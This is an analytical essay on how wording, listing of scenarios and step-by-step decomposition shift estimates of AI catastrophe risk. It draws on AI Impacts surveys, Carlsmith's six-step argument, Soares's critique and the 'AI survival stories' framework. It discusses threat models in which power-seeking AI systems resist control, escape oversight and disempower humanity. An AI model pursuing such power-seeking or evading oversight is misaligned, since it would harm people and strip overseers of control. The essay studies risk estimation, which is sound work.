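| In general terms | In general terms | 1 and 9 | 10% |
| Three routes | In general terms | 1.8 and 9 | 16.7% |
| In general terms | Three ways | 1 and 16.2 | 5.8% |
| Three routes | Three ways | 1.8 and 16.2 | 10% |

With these numbers, the second list exactly cancels the first because both multiply the support by 1.8. Real lists rarely balance exactly. Much of the public argument about AI puts people in the second row, because the person asked "how, exactly?" names ways things could go wrong and nobody has to name ways they could go right.

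The size of the change also depends on a person's initial estimate. Multiplying the support for catastrophe by 1.8 would raise an estimate of 1% to 1.8% and an estimate of 50% to 64%. An experiment could therefore find a large effect among people who are already worried and almost none among skeptics, even if the list multiplied support by the same factor in both groups.

### Doctors and the diagnoses nobody listed

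In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested support theory on doctors, who give probabilities as part of their work. They asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

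Doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above". Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and doctors gave it 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv, and asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes. The outcomes covered every possibility and didn't overlap, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%.

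| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

This is subadditivity, in which people's estimates for the separate parts of an event add up to more than the probability of the whole. To test whether people simply overrate whatever they are asked to evaluate, the researchers asked medical students in Toronto about the same patient. Half estimated the probability that he would survive his hospital stay (78% on average), and the other half estimated the probability that he would die (21%). The two averages add up to 99%, close to the 100% the formula predicts when there are only two possibilities and the question describes both in general terms.

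The physicians went wrong because each compared one specific outcome with a vague "anything else". The same could happen if separate groups estimated the chances of extinction by plague, by nuclear war and by robots. Their answers would probably add up to too high a figure for extinction, and the excess would tend to grow with the number of causes.

New evidence can push the total of people's probabilities for competing possibilities further above 100%. In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 people were told one course that a student had taken and estimated the probability that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course was related to all four subjects, such as statistics, than when it was related to none of them, such as modern physics. The researchers think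 that when people have strong evidence for the possibility they are judging, they examine the alternatives less thoroughly.

An AI that can run a laboratory is evidence of this kind. It makes an engineered plague more plausible, but it also makes AI systems that detect outbreaks and design vaccines more plausible. Someone asked only about the plague may count this evidence toward the plague and forget that it also supports the defenses.

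### Lists that make an outcome seem less likely

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found, in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, that naming possible causes can lower an estimate. Support theory in its original form allows it only to raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. One of the examples they gave 162 students was Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets". Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three phrases cover the same possibilities.

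Across the questions, the average estimate was 56.2 out of 100 when the description included no example. It was almost the same, 57.3, when the description included a typical example such as the tarantulas, but fell to 44.6 with an untypical one such as the horses. The researchers call this drop superadditivity, because people gave the description with a named part a lower probability than the general description.

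Their explanation is that people interpret a general category through its typical members. A student who reads about pets that a child might hate already thinks of something like a tarantula, so naming it adds nothing. Naming horses makes her consider a case she finds unlikely, perhaps in place of more likely ones she would have thought of herself. Reading the word "horses" in a separate memory exercise beforehand made no difference, so the example seems to matter only when it is part of the question.

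Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004). For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from disease. But Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, who review this work in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, say that untypical examples lower the estimate if they have less support than the examples they replace, and raise it if they have more.

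In four experiments with 1,115 people in total, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that, overall, people gave higher probabilities when the listed examples were diverse than when they were similar. One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. A list of AI dangers that covers disease, war and political manipulation may therefore raise estimates more than a list of three viruses.

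Detail can also make an outcome seem less likely when people already have the possibilities in mind. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, ran six studies and found that unpacking often had this effect. They think a detailed description makes an event seem less simple, and people take that as a sign that it is improbable. This resembles the idea that people judge an outcome less likely if it is hard to bring to mind, so the failed replications of the assertiveness experiment are a reason to be careful with the explanation. The six studies still show that a longer description can lower an estimate.

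Other results conflict with the formula itself, which requires the judged probabilities of H and A to add up to 100% if they are the only possibilities. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The average answers added up to less than 100%. Few people know anything that supports either statement, and participants seem to have given a low probability to whichever one they were asked about. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports later experiments that found totals both above and below 100%.

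Most people know little about how a superintelligent machine would behave, so their answers about AI could fall short in the same way. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may be reporting that she knows of little evidence for one. If so, she might also give a surprisingly low chance that humanity keeps control of AI, if asked.

Together, these experiments imply that naming a believable route to catastrophe that a person hadn't thought of should raise her estimate, while naming one she finds outlandish may lower it, even if the speaker offers it as only one possibility among many. *AI 2027*'s bioweapons with a chemical trigger, for example, could lower the estimate of a reader who would have readily accepted "a pandemic". What counts as outlandish depends on the audience. A robot army may seem typical to someone who knows AI from films but atypical to a biosecurity expert,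 so a list that includes one could raise the first person's estimate and lower the expert's.

### Is the higher figure a mistake?

If two descriptions of the same event get different probabilities, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the laws of probability alone can't show which. The 0.14% may have been too low because the forecasters who considered the suspension alone forgot about Poland, or the 0.47% may have been too high because the mention of Poland swayed the other group too much. Neither event happened in 1983, but with probabilities this small, one year without them is almost no evidence of which group was closer.

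The best evidence of a mistake comes from the case of the heart attack patient. All four groups of physicians gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature, so naming an outcome made their estimates less accurate. The physicians can't have learned anything from the question either, because every physician knows a patient might live for between one and ten years.

Other evidence suggests that people neglect real causes until somebody names them. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems at once. The designers had meant the systems to be independent but had run their electrical cables too close together. A safety analysis that left out this kind of fire would have underestimated the chance of a failure, and adding it would have corrected the estimate.

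How much a newly described route to an AI catastrophe should change a person's estimate depends on what the estimate already included. Suppose someone who has considered only war and disease puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and then reads about a gradual loss of control in which people hand over one decision after another to AI. If she thinks this route adds 3% that doesn't overlap with the others, she should move to 13%. If her 10% had already covered it, she should stay at 10%. But the fault-tree experiments suggest that people are bad at knowing what their estimates include. When researchers removed three categories with a combined share of 39% from the diagram, the share people gave to the catch-all category rose by only about six percentage points.

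Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, so that they don't weigh a specific diagnosis against a vague alternative. Applied to AI, this would mean naming ways for a catastrophe not to happen as well as ways for it to happen. That should help, but there is no natural unit for counting routes. Someone could divide "AI progress stalls" into a shortage of chips, a shortage of electricity and a lack of new ideas, or divide engineered disease into a dozen pathogens. Whoever writes the list can therefore still influence the estimate, even without meaning to.

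## How question wording changes AI researchers' answers

Surveys of AI researchers have produced a result much like the one in Istanbul, where forecasters gave a higher probability to a break in diplomatic relations when the question also mentioned an invasion of Poland. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known of these surveys. In summer 2022, it asked some researchers for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

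AI researchers' median estimate was 5% for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction, but 10% for the probability that an inability to control advanced AI causes it. The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because that is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, noticed this immediately and called it weird (Grace 2022). She suggested that it might mean little, because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can be 5% if slightly under half of a group says 10% or more, but it is at least 10% if slightly over half does.

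In October 2023, AI Impacts asked many more people the same two questions and added a version limited to the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for both years.

| Cause named in the question | Year | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
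| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 100-year version describes a narrower event than the first question, so its mean should have been lower, and it was. The version that named loss of control also describes a narrower event, but its mean was higher than the first question's.

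Grace was right about the medians. In 2023, 47% of researchers asked about AI advances gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. That difference of four percentage points doubled the median, but it could be due to chance.

The means are a better test than the medians, which can jump when a few answers change. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 percentage points, but the groups were so small that the margin of error was about 5.4 points. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points and the margin of error about 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Naming loss of control probably raised researchers' estimates by about a fifth, rather than doubling them as the medians suggest.

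Support theory would explain the rise this way: naming a cause brings more evidence to mind than "AI advances" does. Another possibility, based on Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the Istanbul result, is that some researchers judged how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control advanced AI.

### Bigger differences in the same survey

Other changes of wording had larger effects. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

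Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts had asked when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It had also asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem more remote to respondents. If so, being specific made their forecasts decades later, which is the effect skeptics expect when they ask exactly how AI would kill everyone. But Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The wording also differed, because AI Impacts told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

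Naming the alternatives to a catastrophe may also matter. In 2023, researchers also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at everything, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome 9% on average, well below the 14% to 19% they gave when asked only about extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts had told them to assume that such machines would exist, which should have raised their estimate. Doctors showed a similar pattern when they compared one specific outcome with a vague "anything else". However, the size of this effect is very uncertain, because in 2022 the worst of the five outcomes had averaged 14%, close to that year's 15.7% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances.

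### Objections to asking at all

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they give a number.

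The complaint about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the three questions in the table, which don't ask anyone to assume that such machines will exist. However, all the researchers had seen the earlier question, which gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, before they reached those three. The survey therefore can't show how they would have answered without seeing it first.

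Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that half of the respondents had considered everyday problems such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. The median estimate was still 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people who were already worried can't have produced it. She accepts that the forecasts are rough, but argues that they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that policymakers have to rely on guesses about the future anyway.

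This is a good defense of asking the question, and of the finding that many researchers take the risk seriously, but it doesn't make the exact figure reliable. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it doesn't know which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The question about loss of control is slightly more specific, though it names only a broad type of failure, and researchers who saw it gave higher estimates. A full mechanism, with a weapon and a way of delivering it, might have lowered their estimates by giving them more to doubt.

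### What researchers worry about unprompted

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They collected the answers in June and July 2024 and published the results in March 2026. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% (about 125) named existential risk. Alignment and control appeared in 4.0% of answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

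O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology. They criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers to give probabilities, which they think hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their concerns differ.

The two results are compatible, because the same person could give both answers. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 5% chance and is nearly certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos. If asked for her greatest worry, she may well say misinformation, because it is already happening and she might be able to do something about it. She would be among the 97% who didn't name existential risk in the London survey, and exactly at the median in AI Impacts'. People's greatest worry depends on how bad an outcome would be, how soon it might come and how easily it comes to mind, as well as how probable it is. The London question also allowed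 only one answer, so it didn't record anyone's second-greatest worry.

People also express more concern about dangers that somebody names for them. In 2023 AI Impacts gave 1,345 researchers a list of eleven scenarios, one of which was a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. For each scenario, more than 30% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said so about AI helping dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses. The results differ from the London survey's partly because people could rate every item highly instead of choosing one. Only 115 added a concern of their own under "other", as one would expect from the experiments on incomplete car diagrams, although some people may not have wanted to type.

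The London survey is therefore weak evidence of how probable researchers think extinction is, but better evidence that few of them treated it as their main concern, at least in 2024. About 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

### Five scenarios and "other"

AI safety specialists, who think about extinction for a living, might be expected to have particular scenarios in mind. A survey published in 2021 asked them. In August 2020 its organizers wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among five scenarios and a catch-all. (The term "existential catastrophe" is wider than "AI catastrophe" as used here, because it included wars between humans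 that AI had made worse, and futures in which people lose only some of their influence.)

In one scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world. In another, many AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail catastrophically. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The other two scenarios are war and deliberate misuse.

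The median share for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The catch-all had a higher median, 20%, and a mean of 25%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had included in it, most of which had no public write-up. The researchers also disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Their median rating of their own confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

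These shares suggest that refuting one scenario should lower someone's overall estimate only slightly. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and attributes 12.5% of that risk to one scenario. If a critic persuades her that this scenario is impossible, her estimate should fall only to about 8.9%.

Respondents may still have given the catch-all category too low an estimate, as mechanics did with the shortened car diagram. Safety researchers may be better at remembering what a list leaves out, but this can't be checked because nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

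The same shares also make the AI Impacts result look more incoherent. Three of the five scenarios involve AI systems that people fail to control, and the median respondent gave those three 50% in total. If the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw things similarly, the group asked about loss of control should have averaged about 8% (half of 16.2%), or about 11% if everything in the catch-all also counts as loss of control. Its actual average was 19.4%. This comparison between different groups of people is rough, but it shows that the 3.2-point gap probably understates the effect of naming the cause, because a coherent group would have given loss of control a lower number than AI advances in general.

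### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of wording doesn't involve asking how AI would cause a catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk for 169 forecasters. About half were experts and the rest were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. A separate survey of college graduates ran alongside the tournament and used some of the same questions, according to the institute and Bridget Williams.

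When 912 graduates answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute first gave graduates ten examples of probabilities, many of them tiny, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The medians given as percentages were 750,000 and 600,000 times as high, respectively.

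The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. A person who has just read about lightning may look for a number in the same range, while someone asked for a percentage may think mainly of whole numbers from 0 to 100. Either way, most of these graduates can't have been reporting a probability they had already settled on.

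Question wording may sway AI researchers less, because they know more about the subject and are more used to numbers. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who really meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also points out that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, even though they would have had more time to compare extinction with other rare events. These arguments are reasonable, but asking AI researchers for their estimates in the "1 in X" format would test this directly. In late 2025 a staff member at the institute said it was including tests of framing in LEAP, its panel of AI forecasters.

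An increase of a fifth can be detected, though it is tiny next to a factor of 600,000, if everyone answers in the same format and the wordings are assigned at random, because the format then affects both groups equally. But detecting small differences takes many respondents. Answers to the AI Impacts questions varied so much that the 2022 survey, with about 150 people per wording, could reliably detect a gap between the means only if it was about eight points or more, where "reliably" means four times out of five at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 2023 survey could detect a gap of a little over three points. Detecting a one-point gap would take more than 9,000 people per wording, several times as many as answered the whole 2023 survey.

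If a survey of a few hundred people finds that naming a mechanism makes no difference, it has ruled out only a large effect. A comparison between two surveys is even less informative. If one names a mechanism and asks for percentages, while the other names none and asks for "1 in X", nobody can separate the effect of naming the mechanism from the effect of the answer format.

The size of the effect may also depend on the format of the estimates. If naming loss of control always raised estimates by a fifth, a median of 1 in 30 million would rise to 1 in 25 million, a change too small to notice in percentage points. A survey of people who think an AI catastrophe is very improbable should therefore compare ratios, or wording will seem to have no effect on their answers.

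### Estimates from 2026

The AI Impacts figures are now three years old. Newer estimates are much higher, but they come from different kinds of people. In February 2026, people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so it also covered other causes, such as nuclear war.

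*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) reports even higher numbers from the audience of an event at Harvard University, who answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question about AI advances. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and the adapted question added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded".

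People who attend a summit on existential risk, or an evening event about it, are mostly worried already, so these figures don't show that estimates have risen from 5% to 25% or 50% since 2023. Within the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Progress in AI since then has probably raised some estimates, but these surveys can't separate that from the effect of who was surveyed.

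The summit's question also shows that defining the outcome precisely can matter as much as specifying the cause. One attendee put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't have counted a future run by AI as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, so the two could expect the same events and still give different probabilities.

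## Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument and the demand for survival stories

A survey answer is a single number, which doesn't show what the respondent thought would have to happen first. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out his reasoning as six steps to a takeover by AI systems before 2070. He estimated how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

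| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
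| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good the future of civilization could realistically be. He includes the last step because someone might think a future run by AI would be a good one. "AI catastrophe" as used here already covers a permanent loss of control, so the matching figure is 5.4%, his estimate for the first five steps.

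None of the six steps mentions a virus or a robot army. When Marcus asks how machines would get from wanting to take over to killing everybody, he is mostly asking about the step from damage to disempowerment. Someone who finds every proposed weapon implausible can lower the probability of that step from 40% to, say, 5%, which reduces the overall probability to 0.6%.

Carlsmith told readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His own estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high values for every step gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Doubling the disempowerment step to 80% is enough by itself to pass 10%, and anyone who now considers the first two steps certain gets 9.9% without changing the others.

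Carlsmith also warned that the number of steps might affect the answer. If people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, every extra step will lower the final estimate. He reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. The match with his six-step estimate is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He added that a short argument can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to happen.

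### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, gave this problem its name in 2016. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and given him about a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had got through four. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

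Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. One is to estimate the chance of a later step without taking into account that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly. If they do, each of three steps toward catastrophe has an 80% chance, and if they handle it well, each has a 20% chance. Beforehand, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three together gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, people are more likely to be handling AI badly, so the chance of the second rises to 68%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 76%. The correct chance of all three is 26%, about twice as high. Yudkowsky says even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

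People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

The remaining mistake is to keep every estimate near the middle. Six steps that each have a 90% chance will all happen 53% of the time. Someone who writes 80% for each step because 90% sounds overconfident gets 26%. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method, and Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

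That goes too far, because the multiplication itself is valid:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This holds for any three events, however closely connected. If the total is too low, either one of the estimates is too low or a route is missing from the list. Someone who refuses to multiply still has to believe something about each step, and refusing makes it harder for anyone, including her, to find the weak one.

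The worst case of the fallacy that Yudkowsky cited was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) he questioned whether multiplying the probabilities of steps was a fallacy. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it one. One participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Silver's wrong forecast is only one case, and even Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015.

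Guessing the total directly has its own bias. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a 1974 passage in which Kahneman says people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little. So a direct guess may be too high, while multiplying six estimates that are each too low gives a total that is too low.

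### What superforecasters made of the six steps

The company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's argument, and he reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, compared with his original 5%, which might suggest that they were simply less worried about AI.

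The totals hide where the forecasts differ. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Multiplied together, their first three come to 42% and his to 21%, while their last three come to 0.5% and his to 25%. They thought it twice as likely that people would have both the means and the motive to build such systems while alignment remained hard, but about fifty times less likely that this would then end in catastrophe. The biggest gap was over whether serious damage would grow into disempowerment (5% against 40%), which is the step where critics ask "how, exactly?"

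The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole. This gap also seems to support Yudkowsky, but medians can produce one even when no forecaster has made a mistake. For example, three forecasters might judge two steps, with one giving 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But multiplying each forecaster's own estimates gives 9%, 9% and 1%, which have a median of 9%.

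The same superforecasters answered a question with fewer steps. They gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. If it did, they saw a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, though the later deadline could account for much of the difference from 1%.

### Many ways to fail

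Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. He wrote that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n steps a probability near 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two.

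Soares also tested himself. In three steps, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In six steps, his quick answers multiplied to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had partly committed the fallacy. But the change in the number of steps lowered his estimate by only eight points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart on the same three steps, so most of their disagreement was about AI rather than how the question was divided.

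Soares mainly objected that Carlsmith had broken catastrophe into steps when he should have done this for survival. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires several things to go right. Researchers have to solve alignment in time. The organization that gets there first has to tell real solutions from fake ones and avoid leaking its technology. Governments have to refrain from wrecking the effort. Because there are many ways to fail, refuting one leaves the others. Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

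Soares illustrated such an argument with numbers. He supposed that surviving until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these estimates, which weren't his own, gives humanity a 22.5% chance.

Carlsmith replied that the argument depends on whether survival really requires all three conditions, and that there is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years or with a mediocre research culture. In his view, an argument has a true number of conditions, and the skill is in finding it. For example, being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, just after winning the lottery, really does require three unlikely events. He also doubted that takeovers that skip one of his steps make up close to half of the risk.

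Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the argument, had a complaint similar to Soares's. Carlsmith asks whether people will avoid catastrophe. Lifland thought readers would estimate a higher risk if Carlsmith instead asked whether people will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Avoiding disaster until 2070 can sound easy because it doesn't require anything in particular to happen.

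Soares's list is open to the same objection as Silver's. If people are competent enough to solve one of his problems, they are probably competent enough to solve others, so multiplying the separate chances would make survival look too unlikely. Soares accepts this, but he says the shared cause is humanity's general competence, which he rates poorly, citing the American government's response to COVID. A reader who disagrees with that assessment should reject his 90%, however many items are on the list.

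A commenter called titotal found a more serious gap. Soares's list has no entry for whether an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and Soares seems to treat this as nearly certain. A skeptic who asks "how, exactly?" wants to discuss that step, but a list of what people must get right has no obvious place for it.

Listing routes to catastrophe can also inflate an estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.6%. Someone who thinks 1% sounds too dismissive and writes 3% for each gets 26%. The routes also may not be independent. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands makes some disasters less likely but makes it easier for those few to seize power. So closing one route doesn't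 always lower the total risk by that route's share.

### How would humanity survive?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask the skeptics to do the explaining. If AI doesn't destroy humanity, they say, one of four things will probably have prevented it:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
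- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such goals.

They see problems with each story. The money and talent going into AI make a permanent plateau unlikely, and a ban would require the whole world to stop racing to build it. Powerful AI systems would compete with humans for resources and resist control. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly, because small risks accumulate over the next few thousand years, the period they are considering. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year amounts to a 63% chance over a thousand years.

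The chance of destruction is the chance that all four survival stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues calculate it for several imaginary people by multiplying the four chances of failure. Each percentage below is the chance that a story comes true if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
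| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They also say that someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25% should put the chance of destruction between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%. They say the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is actually 6,561 times the optimist's. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

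From this, Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of preventing catastrophe if neither plateau happens to get the risk down to 5%. This is a good challenge to anyone who dismisses the danger without saying what would prevent it. It is weaker as evidence for the 5% figure, since someone with reasons to be confident in one of the stories can reach a far lower estimate.

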